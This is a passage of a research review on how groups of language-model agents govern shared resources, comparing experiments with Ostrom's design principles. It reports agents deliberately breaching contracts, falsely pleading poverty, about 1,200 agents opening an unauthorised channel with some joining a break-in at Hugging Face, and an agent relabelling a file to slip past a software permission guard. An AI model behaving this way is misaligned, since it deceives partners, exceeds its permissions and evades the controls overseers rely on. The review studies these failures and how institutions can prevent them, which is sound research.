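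The treasury lets the agents solve the problem without removing anyone. The group is 7 tons short each round, or at most 84 tons over the year, and the treasury holds 100. The agents only have to fish sustainably and pass a law that pays the money out. Yet 29 of the 40 groups failed. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three each, and no other model succeeded.

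GPT-5.4 Nano's groups never produced a valid law, so they failed at the proposal stage. One Mistral Small 4 group passed a law to top up poor agents' accounts, but its author left out the step that takes the money from the treasury. The mistake went undetected in the sandbox because no agent was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment. Whenever an agent was poor enough, the software cancelled the payment because it would have created money from nothing. So a group can pass a law and have software that runs it, yet still get no benefit from it.

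Extended reasoning made agents more willing to pass every kind of law, raising their approval rate from 24% of proposals to 62%. Reasoning models often free-rode in the public goods game, where free-riding benefits the individual. But on a lake that can't feed everyone, an agent that thinks carefully is more likely to realize that doing nothing is fatal.

The single ruler could enact laws without a vote, and the software blocked any law that would remove the ruler. The effect of abolishing the vote was clearest with Qwen 3.5 122B. Under majority rule, its agents proposed 50 removals, passed none, and starved in every run. With a ruler, seven removals took effect, and four of five groups avoided starvation. But abolishing the vote helps only if an agent was already proposing the right law. When the ruler ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or GPT-5.4 Nano, it never proposed a removal, and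 none of those groups succeeded. Overall, the improvement over majority rule was not statistically significant.

### Leaders who can only persuade

Electing a leader requires less of a group, because the members only have to recognise a good plan and follow it. In Faulkner and colleagues' version of GovSim, four of the agents are candidates, prompted to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. In each of up to six rounds, every candidate writes an agenda and the remaining agents vote. The winner's agenda goes into every agent's prompt, but each agent still decides privately how much to catch. Afterwards, the leader can criticise overfishing agents in the discussion but can't stop them.

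Averaged over all settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish than groups without leaders, but the benefit varied widely. The table shows the average number of rounds survived when the prompt told agents to be honest.

| Model and group size | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
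| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

Gemini's groups hardly needed a leader to survive, but they were too cautious without one. Electing a leader raised their total catch from 114 to 213 tons. When the prompt allowed deception, GPT-4.1's groups of eight lasted about 3.3 rounds with an elected leader and 3.4 without one.

The leader's plan must account for much of the improvement. In elected groups, four of the eight agents are candidates, and some of those have prompts that tell them to care about others, so the gain there could come from the considerate fishers alone. But groups with a fixed prosocial leader did even better, with only one such agent in eight.

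In every row of the table, groups with a fixed prosocial leader survived longer than groups with an elected one. Groups with a fixed competitive leader did very badly, and GPT-4o's survived for only 1.1 rounds. So the main use of an election is to avoid a bad leader when nobody knows in advance who is who. The voters were good at this, and often gave competitive candidates no votes. People may need elections for another reason. In Uganda, Guy Grossman and Delia Baldassarri found that leaders of farmers' groups had to be elected to get members to cooperate, according to The Living Library's *nsf funded research on elections and cooperation*. The agents followed an appointed leader as readily as an elected one, provided it had a good plan.

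Candidates who lose an election keep fishing. In one setting, GPT-4o agents were free to deceive, and the candidates were one prosocial agent, two individualistic agents and one competitive agent. The prosocial candidate generally won the most votes in groups like this. But the competitive agent took about 24 tons a round and the individualistic agents took about 15 each, although a full lake could sustain only about 6 tons per agent. These groups lasted 1.8 rounds on average. They voted for a reasonable plan but failed because some members ignored it and nobody could make them comply.

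### Breaking an agreement on purpose

More capable models don't necessarily keep their agreements either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents that agree on contracts with each other as customers and suppliers. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than a benchmark program by breaking the contract in up to 42% of games against a customer that was willing to cooperate.

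A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. Agents kept breaking contracts even when they could almost always have met the terms. When the other side cheated, they retaliated in about 90% or more of the relevant games, so they clearly understood what a breach was. The contracts in Tewolde's experiments worked much better, but there the program moved the points, so agents could not back out.

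It is an open question whether agents that have lived under an enforced rule for a while would keep it once enforcement stops. Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues tested their fishery with programs that followed fixed formulas, and cooperation collapsed soon after they switched off punishment in round 15. *PAVE* (2026) points out that the main studies of enforcement among language model agents have not tried this. Rehm's simulation would suit such a test well. Researchers could let a group pass a catch limit, switch off the software halfway through the year, and see whether the agents still keep to the limit they voted for.

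## How far does the environment decide the outcome?

In some environments, a group's choices have very little effect on the outcome. Rehm's smallest lake, for example, could not feed five agents however they fished. It is harder to say what is at fault when a resource could support everybody if they all used slightly less.

*Draining the Energy Commons* creates this situation with four agents that share an energy reserve. Each agent produces electricity by day, uses it at night, and is prompted to keep its own service running throughout the run. The agents can't talk, vote or punish, and they can't see what the others take. The researchers keep all of this constant and change how fast the reserve refills.

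### A reserve that regrows

The reserve refills by a logistic rule, like the lake in Gupta's experiment. If it holds $S$ units out of a capacity of $K$, and $r$ is the growth rate, it gains

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

each round. A nearly empty reserve has little to grow from, and a nearly full one has little room to grow. Regrowth peaks when the reserve is half full, at $rK/4$. With $K = 100$ and $r = 0.4$, the reserve gains 10 units a round when it holds 50, but only 6.4 when it holds 20 or 80.

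Suppose four users each need 3 units a round. Together they need 12, or 1.2 times the peak of 10, so no level of the reserve can supply them forever. The table shows what happens if the reserve starts at 50 and they always take what they need.

| Round | Reserve at the start | Regrowth | Most each user can take without shrinking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
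| 9 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 6.4, then empty | 2.4 | 0.6 |

If each user took 2.5 units from the start, the reserve would stay at 50. Users who wait until the 13th round have to cut back to 1.2 units each, and that only keeps the reserve from shrinking further.

### Where the groups start to fail

In the experiment, the reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each agent has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so the group falls 11 kWh short each night. An agent can store its surplus in its own battery or give some to the reserve, and it can cut its night-time use by up to 3 kWh. If the reserve runs short, the agents buy expensive power from the grid.

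The researchers ran ten groups of each model at four ratios of need to peak regrowth. They measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half its capacity at the end of the night, averaged over 24 rounds. A gap of 0.4 means the reserve averaged 40% below that level.

| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
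| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The reserve held at ratios up to 1.0, but all three models overdrew it at 1.1 and 1.2. Every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run of the same model at 1.0, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The program doesn't let an agent request more than it still needs after using its battery. Agents that store all their surplus therefore can't draw more than 11 kWh a night between them, which the reserve can replace when the ratio is 1.0 or below. Taking whatever they need is harmless up to that ratio but ruinous above it, so this result doesn't mean that scarcity made the agents greedier.

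Grok's groups seem to have stored all their surplus, switched nothing off and requested whatever they still lacked. If agents do this at a ratio of 1.2, their requests average 1.11 times peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds, and the reserve runs dry in about round 14. The requests of Grok's groups also averaged 1.11 times peak regrowth, and their reserves ran dry in round 14.3 on average.

After that, Grok's groups were short by more than 100 kWh over the rest of the run. They bought only 28 kWh from the grid, so they must have covered most of the rest by using less electricity. The four agents could have kept the reserve going with less than half that reduction if they had together cut about 2 kWh a night from the start. They were willing to cut back, but did so only once the reserve was empty.

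### Impatient, or badly informed?

To check that the groups could have avoided this, the researchers calculated what two kinds of ideal player would do. A social planner picks one policy for all four agents to maximise the group's total service. Under open access, each player maximises its own service and ignores the effect on the others. Both calculations use the value

$$U_i = -\sum_t \gamma^t \left(f_{i,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{i,t}\right),$$

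where $f$ is the power agent $i$ buys from the grid in round $t$, $c$ is the use it switches off, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. Service ten rounds ahead is worth 60% as much as service now if $\gamma = 0.95$, but only 35% if $\gamma = 0.90$.

The planner keeps the reserve at or above half capacity at every ratio, so sustaining it was possible. Even the selfish players do this if $\gamma$ is at least 0.94. At 0.90 they drain it about as badly as Grok did, with a gap of 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2. The researchers therefore say that the models behaved like "impatient optimisers", because the reserve declined as it would have under players who gave the future too little weight. They don't claim that the models have a discount factor, and they say that poor planning or a poor grasp of regrowth could produce the same pattern.

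Impatience doesn't explain all of their results. In another test, they made the reserve refill faster and raised the agents' needs so that the ratio stayed at 1.2. Selfish players with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.90$ would have had a gap of 0.19, but GPT-5.4-mini's groups had a gap of 0.63. The main test suggests a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92 for this model, while the result with the faster reserve would require one below 0.90.

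The agents also didn't know how long the run would last. A discount factor of 0.90 is equivalent to expecting about 10 more rounds, and one of 0.95 to expecting about 20. An agent that expected a short run could drain the reserve without being impatient.

I think the prompt's description of the reserve is a bigger problem. Agents read that there is "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true only above half capacity. Below that, a lower reserve refills more slowly, and an empty one doesn't refill at all unless the agents put energy back in. The prompt does include a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity. But at a ratio of 1.2, capacity fell by only 5 to 7 kWh out of 60, and the loss of regrowth did far more damage.

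Agents could see each day's expected inflow, but the program didn't show them earlier rounds, so they couldn't notice that the inflow was shrinking. A patient agent that believed the prompt might reasonably have drawn the reserve down to make it refill faster, whereas the ideal players had the true equation.

The missing information didn't make failure inevitable. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's gap at a ratio of 1.2 fell from 0.46 to 0.10, though its groups still overdrew the reserve. GPT's and Grok's gaps did not improve. Rerunning the experiment with the regrowth curve in the prompt would be easy and would show how much of the failure came from the description.

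The agents are only partly to blame, because they had no means of coordinating. Each needed to save about half a kWh a night, and four copies of one model in identical positions might have settled on this without talking. But an agent that saves alone shares the benefit with three others and doesn't know whether they are saving too. People in the 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner also did badly when they couldn't talk, and much better once they could. The energy experiment shows how these agents behave without institutions, but not whether they would have created any if they had been given the means.

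### Who interacts with whom

Each agent in the energy commons affects all the others equally, but agents in larger societies deal mostly with a few neighbours, and the pattern of links might decide whether cooperation survives. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, tested whether it does with 40 agents that played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 50 rounds. After 30 rounds, the program turned six of the agents into defectors.

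They compared three networks. In the small-world network, agents have about six links each, mostly to others nearby, plus a few long-distance ones. The scale-free network has a few hubs with many links, and the random network links agents at random. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequal the payoffs were, where 0 means everyone earned the same.

| Network | Cooperation just before the shock | Lowest point afterwards | Last ten rounds | Gini coefficient |
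|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 68% | 45% | 59.5% | 0.24 |
| Random | 68% | 42.5% | 54.8% | 0.36 |
| Scale-free | 68.5% | 35% | 46.0% | 0.42 |

The type of network made almost no difference until the shock, and the table reports only one run of each. The researchers repeated only the small-world version, and its ten runs imply a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The random network's result could therefore easily be chance, while the scale-free network's result probably reflects a real difference. The inequality arises mostly because agents add up their payoffs over all their links, and the biggest hub had 17.

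It is also doubtful whether these results reflect how language models behave. A formula written by the researchers updated each agent's tendency to cooperate, giving 40% of the weight to imitating successful neighbours, 35% to the agent's own payoffs and 25% to the model's advice. The program then reduced the advice's weight to roughly 6% of the total, based on the agent's trust in it and the model's confidence. The model had more influence on individual moves, at about a quarter.

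Even so, changing the model made more difference than changing the network. On the same small-world network, cooperation ended at 60% with Llama-3.3-70B and at 34% with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B. In runs without a shock, raising the agents' average initial tendency to cooperate from 25% to 40% also raised final cooperation, from 40% to 69%.

When models make the choices themselves, the network may matter less. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed about 600 agents on the networks from an earlier experiment with people. Agents running on Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time on a regular grid and 31% on a network where some agents had two links and others had 16. People had cooperated 37% and 41% of the time on the same two networks, so the network made little difference to them either. Cooperation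 differed markedly among the nine models tested on the grid.

*NetworkGames* (2025) found that small-world networks undermine stable cooperation because defection spreads quickly along the long-distance links, which is the opposite of de Curtò and de Zarzà's result. Until somebody repeats these experiments with the same game, the same model and many runs, there is little reason to think that a better network would rescue a failing group.

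### Which actions are available, and where

Small practical rules can matter more than the network. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues first rebuilt the Emergence World town, all the agents in their pilot runs ran out of energy and died. The researchers added paid work, but many agents still died with credits in their accounts because they stopped recharging. In one of three towns where software blocked every crime, only three of the ten agents survived. The researchers then made the program recharge any agent that had credits but no energy, along with other changes, and none of the next five crime-free towns collapsed.

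The Grok town in Emergence World might therefore have lasted much longer with an automatic recharge, no matter how much its agents fought. The recharge would have changed the survival figures that most press coverage reported, without improving the agents' conduct.

The rules for reporting crimes had a similar effect. When agents had to walk to the police station, they reported 16% of crimes in towns that relied on witnesses and 4% in towns with a signed record of every action. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third in both kinds of town. Many agents apparently didn't want to make the trip, which could be mistaken for indifference to enforcing rules if only the first version had been run.

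### Are the agents acting out a story?

A more basic objection is that the agents aren't responding to the dilemma. A language model continues text, and a prompt about rival companies or a town with an arson tool suggests how the story should go. More generally, *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that agents in a conventional simulation follow defined rules that researchers can inspect, whereas language model agents generate narratives from the text they receive. This makes them lifelike, but also makes it hard to know what caused a result.

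There is good evidence that wording matters even when the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) used published results for three models and four games to compare prompts about business with prompts about sharing among friends. The stories about friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, even after the analysis shrank the reported effects to be cautious. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched a grid together, and one sentence about how to begin changed the group's payoff more than three times as much as the choice of network did.

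The rebuilt town provides the strongest support for the objection. The profile of its worst offender, Anchor, calls for "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. In the second of the four studies there, punching and intimidating others also raised an agent's influence, which raised its pay. When the researchers removed the benefits of influence, crime fell in three of six matched pairs of runs and rose in the other three. Anchor appears to have been acting out its assigned role whether or not it gained from crime.

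But a role doesn't determine what an agent does. Anchor had the same role in the original Claude town and committed no crimes there. The energy commons prompt contains no villains or rivalries, and the agents there still drained the reserve.

Some behaviour also stays the same when the story around the game changes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their sanctioning game as a community project and found that the main differences between the models remained. Llama's agents contributed 18.8 tokens instead of 18.7. However, the share of free-riders among o1-mini's agents fell from 69% to 46%, a large drop given that only the story had changed. They ran the new version only once, so this may be partly due to chance.

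An agent can cause harm whether or not it is acting out a role. If it empties a reserve because its role suggests it, the reserve is still empty, and agents in real use have roles in their prompts too. But the role matters when estimating how often a model would cause harm under a different prompt, and most claims that models are selfish or peaceful are claims of that kind.

### How to test for role-play

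One test is to remove anything in the prompt that suggests how to behave, as *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) did in a study of how norms form. Its standard prompt gives each agent a number for its tendency to cooperate. The researchers tried removing the number, removing all guidance about the agent's internal state, and replacing verbs that imply helping the group with neutral ones. Some models were sensitive to broader changes in the prompt, but the pattern was not consistent across model families. A result from one model and one prompt could therefore mislead in either direction.

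Interaction might make this worse. If a slightly colder prompt makes one agent defect, the others may respond in kind, and a small change in wording could ruin the whole group. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers reword the prompt and record how much cooperation changes when the agent plays against fixed programs ($S_{\text{fixed}}$) and when it plays against another agent running on the same model ($S_{\text{LLM}}$). The difference is the amplification:

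$$A = S_{\text{LLM}} - S_{\text{fixed}}.$$

If new wording shifts cooperation by 5 percentage points against the programs and by 20 against another agent, interaction has added 15 points to the shift. A negative difference would mean that interaction dampens the effect. The wording changes include presenting the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence, and giving it a summary of earlier rounds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should test the effects of such changes before they call a model cooperative or selfish.

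The reverse test, which changes the payoffs but keeps the story, would be even more useful. An agent that understands its situation should change its behaviour when the incentives change, rather than carry on as if following a script. Removing the rewards for crime in the rebuilt town was a test of this kind, and Anchor carried on as before. Someone could run a similar test in GovSim by making the fish triple each month instead of doubling, while leaving the text about fishermen and overfishing unchanged. The agents could then safely take two thirds of a full lake. If they still took half, they would probably be repeating a familiar answer.

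### Blocking harmful actions in software

If behaviour depends this much on the model and the prompt, it may be safer to control what agents can do. Emergence AI concluded this from its five towns and called for "formally verified safety architectures", according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that language models need a scaffold that can constrain their actions with mathematical certainty.

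An agent in these simulations acts by asking a program to carry out a command, such as moving to the library or setting fire to it. The program first checks the command against a list of rules and rejects it if it breaks one, whatever the agent's reasons. Akkil and colleagues built some rules of this kind into Emergence World, including one that rejected votes from agents outside the town hall, but they did not include a rule against arson.

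Hyland-Wood and colleagues used software to block crimes, and no blocked crime succeeded. In some towns, the software allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching. A list of forbidden actions therefore also has to cover what agents might do instead.

Blocking crimes also can't make agents look after themselves. Seven agents died in the town that had no crime. Nor can it stop agents from doing harm by talking. The software can check which agent used a command and how many times, but not whether a message is misleading. The Claude agents that falsely pleaded poverty used ordinary messages. A program could compare such a claim with the sender's balance, but for most lies there is no similar record to check.

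A shared resource poses a different problem because no single action is obviously wrong. Taking 2.75 kWh from the energy reserve is harmless at a ratio of 0.8 but slowly depletes the reserve at 1.2. To protect the reserve at the higher ratio, the software would have to limit each agent to about 2.3 kWh a night. At the lower ratio, the same limit would make agents go without power for no reason. The software can enforce either number perfectly, but someone has to work out which is right, persuade the others to accept it and change it when the reserve changes.

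## Do Ostrom's principles carry over to language model agents?

Ostrom's eight design principles describe human groups that agreed on their own rules and kept revising them for generations. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) treats such findings as only a starting point for agents, because groups of agents may not behave like groups of people.

There is some reason to think that groups of agents and groups of people face the same problems. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, matches nearly all the failures in a catalogue drawn from 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work to problems that scholars have long studied in human organisations. But broad categories can fit almost any failure, and a solution that works for people may not work for agents with the same problem.

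### Five experiments against the eight principles

The table shows how far five of the main experiments followed Ostrom's principles. It covers the rules the agents operated under, regardless of how well the agents used them. "Partial" means the agents had some of what the principle requires, or could have created it themselves.

| Principle | GovSim | Sanctioning game | Energy commons | Emergence World | GovSim-SelfGovern |
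|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Present: five fixed agents, one lake of known size | Partial: seven fixed players, but anyone can join either group | Present: four fixed users, one reserve | Partial: ten known residents, but no single shared resource | Present: five named agents, one lake |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions, benefits match costs | Partial: agents can agree on a limit that suits the stock | Absent: equal shares of the pot whatever each paid | Absent: giving to the reserve earns no extra claim on it | Partial: agents vote one another grants for their work | Partial: laws can adjust limits to the stock |
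| 3. Collective choice | Partial: agents discuss limits but can't make them binding | Partial: agents choose between two sets of rules but can't change either | Absent: no way to talk or make rules | Present: any agent can propose a law, and 70% support passes it | Present: agents pass, amend and repeal laws |
| 4. Monitoring | Present: a moderator announces every catch | Partial: contributions are visible, but labels change every round | Partial: agents see the expected inflow but not one another's use | Partial: victims and bystanders can identify thieves, but the full log is for researchers | Present: laws can read every agent's catch |
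| 5. Graduated sanctions | Absent: agents can only complain | Partial: agents can punish more heavily, but can't recognise repeat offenders | Absent: no sanctions | Partial: laws can take credits or delete agents, but there is no scale | Partial: the penalty grows with the excess catch, but not with repetition |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Partial: monthly discussion | Absent: agents can't talk | Absent: agents can't talk | Partial: agents can file complaints, but these have no effect | Partial: discussion every round, but no appeals |
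| 7. Right to organise | Absent: no outside authority | Absent: no outside authority | Absent: no outside authority | Partial: an administrator program carries out approved proposals | Partial: the software accepts laws within fixed limits |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Absent: one group | Absent: no level above the two groups | Absent: one group | Absent: one town | Absent: one group |

Only 7 of the table's 40 entries are "present", and no experiment has all eight principles. So a group's failure in one of these simulations can't show that the principles don't work for agents. The table is also a poor guide to which society should do best, because the resources differed so much. The energy commons has the fewest principles, yet its reserve held whenever the agents needed no more than could grow back.

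Some of the entries for monitoring overstate how well the principle is met. Human groups succeeded most reliably when the monitors were users themselves or were accountable to the users. In GovSim and GovSim-SelfGovern, a program does the monitoring, and the agents can neither check its work nor replace it. This does no harm as long as the program is honest, but when Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave a town a cheating host, innocent agents suffered.

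### What the experiments leave out

None of the five experiments tests nested organisation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes a little closer by arranging the relationships among GovSim's agents in a chain, a star or a tree, but the agents still fish one lake as one group. A proper test would need two or more groups, each with its own rules, and an agreement between them about a shared resource, like the ditches of the Taos Valley, which share a river.

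Recognition by outside authorities is almost as neglected, because most simulations contain no authority outside the group. The closest thing is the validator in GovSim-SelfGovern, a program Rehm uses to check laws. It keeps checking laws after they pass, and if part of a law breaks a fixed limit, it overrides that part and notifies all the agents. Researchers could test whether recognition matters to agents by having the validator strike down valid laws at random and seeing whether the agents stop proposing them.

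It isn't obvious that outsiders should grant agents this right at all. Törnberg opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and in terms of cooperation alone they were one of the more successful agent societies on record. But about 700 of them also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out more about the tests.

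Törnberg therefore separates what a group of agents can accomplish from whether it stays within the purposes people have set. In this scheme, humans set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents decide how to pursue the goals. This gives agents a much narrower right to organise than Ostrom wanted for fishers and farmers.

### Agents that can start again under a new name

Graduated sanctions require a group to know who has offended before, as farmers do when a neighbour repeatedly takes water out of turn. If an operator replaces an agent with a fresh copy after every offence, the group can't track its record. Suppose the fine for a first offence is 1 token and doubles each time. An agent that offends five times pays 31 tokens in total, but five copies that offend once each pay only 5. Replacement also undermines reputation and weakens the boundary around the group, since an expelled member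 can return as a new copy.

This has already been a problem outside simulations. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open ecosystem where people run their own agents and download skills for them from a public registry. An attacker uploaded 1,184 malicious skills. According to Ruan, the only identity check was that a publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old, so the attacker could return with a new account and lose nothing.

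One remedy is to hold the operator responsible instead of the agent. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents in which each operator has a lasting identity. Operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews and spend credits to submit papers, so they can't escape the obligation to review by switching agents. Törnberg describes the design but gives no results. Such a scheme also needs reliable links between agents and the people behind them. Srinivasan (2026), discussing legal liability, warns that without such links no one can trace a harmful action to the responsible party, even with perfect logs.

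Ostrom's farmers also had a lasting stake in the outcome, because they owned land on the ditch and expected to need its water for years. A simulated fisherman has no such stake, and how much it seems to care about its own survival depends heavily on the prompt, as Rehm's votes on removal showed. Ruan suggests requiring a deposit that the operator loses if the agent misbehaves. That gives the operator a stake, but it won't stop one who expects to gain more than the deposit by cheating.

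Agents also forget, and their owners can change them overnight. A village loses its members one at a time, so those who remain can teach the newcomers. Ruan points out that when a developer releases a new model, many owners may switch at once, which can abruptly change how the whole population behaves. The rules might survive in a file, but they would then govern agents that did not help make them and may respond to them differently. If agents are replaced faster than the society can test and instruct the new ones, Ruan expects organised government to give way to improvised enforcement.

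### Five votes from one model

Collective choice helps human groups partly because members notice different things. If five voters each judge a law correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If the five are copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Real copies fall between these two cases because their answers vary a little at random.

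In Rehm's simulation, one model did every job in a run. It fished, drafted the laws, repaired them, wrote the summaries that voters read, and cast the votes. An agent that misunderstood the lake when drafting a law was therefore likely to face voters with the same misunderstanding. Törnberg proposes drawing reviewers from different model families where possible, and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. Both are easy to do, but a mixed population loses one advantage of identical agents, which sometimes settle on the same fair share without discussing it.

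### Values that Ostrom could take for granted

Ruan makes a more basic objection, arguing that the principles leave out institutions that preserve a society's values, which every agent society needs. Ruan draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that any lasting society has to secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Dividing each function into four gives 16 kinds of institution. Ruan finds that Ostrom's eight principles cover eight of these, but none of the four that preserve values.

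On this view, Ostrom's principles could leave out how values come to be shared because she studied local communities whose members already had values in common. Children in a village learn its idea of fairness as they grow up, without needing a rule for it. Agents that belong to strangers and meet on the internet have no shared upbringing, so an agent society has to produce shared values and keep checking that they last. Ruan proposes that every new agent pass a behavioural test and that its owner accept a constitution. A monitoring body would then sample the agents' behaviour and call in people if it drifts too far.

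The grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ruan calls it an interpretive aid and accepts that another theory would reveal different gaps. But without using the grid, critics of Ostrom such as Singleton and Taylor reached a similar conclusion about the human groups she studied.

Agents also start with some values. Moral stories raised cooperation in all nine models that Backmann and colleagues tested, presumably because of what the models had learned in training. But a different prompt can easily change how agents act. That sensitivity to prompts supports Ruan's case for continuous monitoring better than it supports the idea that agents start with no common values.

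Groups also need local knowledge to make rules that fit local conditions, and this knowledge is hard to replace. Farmers learn how their ditch behaves by using it for years, whereas agents mostly know what is in the prompt. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, the prompt was misleading about how the reserve refills, and the group had no experienced member who could correct it.

### What software makes easier

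In other ways, Ostrom's principles should be easier for agents to follow than for people. Nepalese households had to pay two forest guards and then check their work, but a program can record everything agents do for almost nothing. Akkil and colleagues logged every action, message and vote in their towns. Giving agents access to such a record would largely solve the problem of finding out who did what.

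Software can also carry out a penalty without any member having to give something up to enforce it, which removes the second-order dilemma. Agents can try out a law on a copy of their world before they vote, which a village cannot do. However, Rehm's preview left out removals that would happen only later. On the smallest lake, 34% of removal laws passed when the preview showed no victim, compared with 6% when it named one.

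An automatic rule also works only as well as the records it relies on. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests this with a planning agent that holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. Sending the file to another organisation without approval breaks the rules but earns 10 points. Getting approval first earns 9, and using a colleague instead earns between 2 and 10. The table shows the results of 384 runs for each way of controlling the agent.

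| Control | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission in the prompt | 7 | 93.5% |
| Software checks the file's current permission | 22 | 93.2% |
| Software checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

In all 22 violations under the first software guard, the agent made a routine change to the file, such as relabelling it, which reset its current permission to "allowed", and then sent the file out. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them, although nothing in the prompt told it to look for a loophole. A guard that checked the file's original permission stopped every attempt. So software-enforced rules can work extremely well, but somebody has to anticipate how agents might get around them.

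The greatest advantage may be for research. Ostrom could not give the same village two different sets of rules, but Törnberg proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions. Testing every combination of eight principles would take 256 versions of a simulation, but a standard statistical design can estimate each principle's average effect with 16 versions, as long as the principles don't interact in complicated ways. At 40 runs per version, that is 640 runs, less than twice the number in Rehm's main experiments.

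### Should we align the model or the institution?

Developers usually try to make a system safe by training its model. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when agents share a finite resource, such as computing power or a public database. Agents that each behave well towards their own users can still ruin the resource together. They want researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", which means testing a model under different kinds of enforcement, alongside different agents, and with different ways of repairing cooperation after it breaks down.

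*Institutional AI* (2026) expresses doubt that the common practice of training models on human ratings of their replies will be enough in the long run for agents that act in the world. A companion paper on collusion between simulated firms, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), examines whether an agent's surroundings make it worthwhile to comply.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, offers a way to see how an institution could do this without changing any model. He treats Ostrom's principles as rules that alter the game so that cooperation pays, and uses an equation from evolutionary biology to track the result. Let $\pi$ be how much an agent contributes and $w$ how many imitators it attracts. The average contribution then changes according to

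$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{\pi} = \operatorname{Cov}_g(w^g, \pi^g) + \mathbb{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Cov}_i(w_i^g, \pi_i^g)\big].$$

The first term is positive if generous groups attract more imitators than selfish ones. The second compares agents within the same group, and it is negative if free-riders earn more and users copy whoever earns most. Sanctions can make it positive, as they do in the sanctioning game if all six other agents punish a free-rider. The equation is only an accounting identity, so we can't use it to predict whether they will.

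Akkil and colleagues also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a suitable prompt can bring that behaviour out. Training can make such a prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. This matters most in open societies, where a stranger may be trying to manipulate the agents. A closed group of cooperative agents, such as five sharing a lake, doesn't need a guarantee against every possible prompt.

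The opposing view is that better models will make such institutions less necessary. None of the researchers who study agent societies clearly argues for this view, but some of their results support it. All of Emergence World's towns had the same laws, and, as Fortune noted, only the Claude town kept both order and its entire population. In Abdullah X's experiment, a clearly written rule worked as well as the best software guard. Agents that had read the rule never attempted a violation, while those facing the software guard attempted violations in 51 runs, and the guard stopped them.

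These results are limited evidence about societies. Only one agent made decisions in Abdullah X's task, and it never gave up more than 1 point by obeying the rule. Adding information to the successful prompt also brought back seven violations, which suggests that this kind of obedience is fragile. When agents would all gain by breaking a rule together, telling them not to may have little effect. Ruan cites the collusion experiment as a case where written prohibitions failed and enforcement worked.

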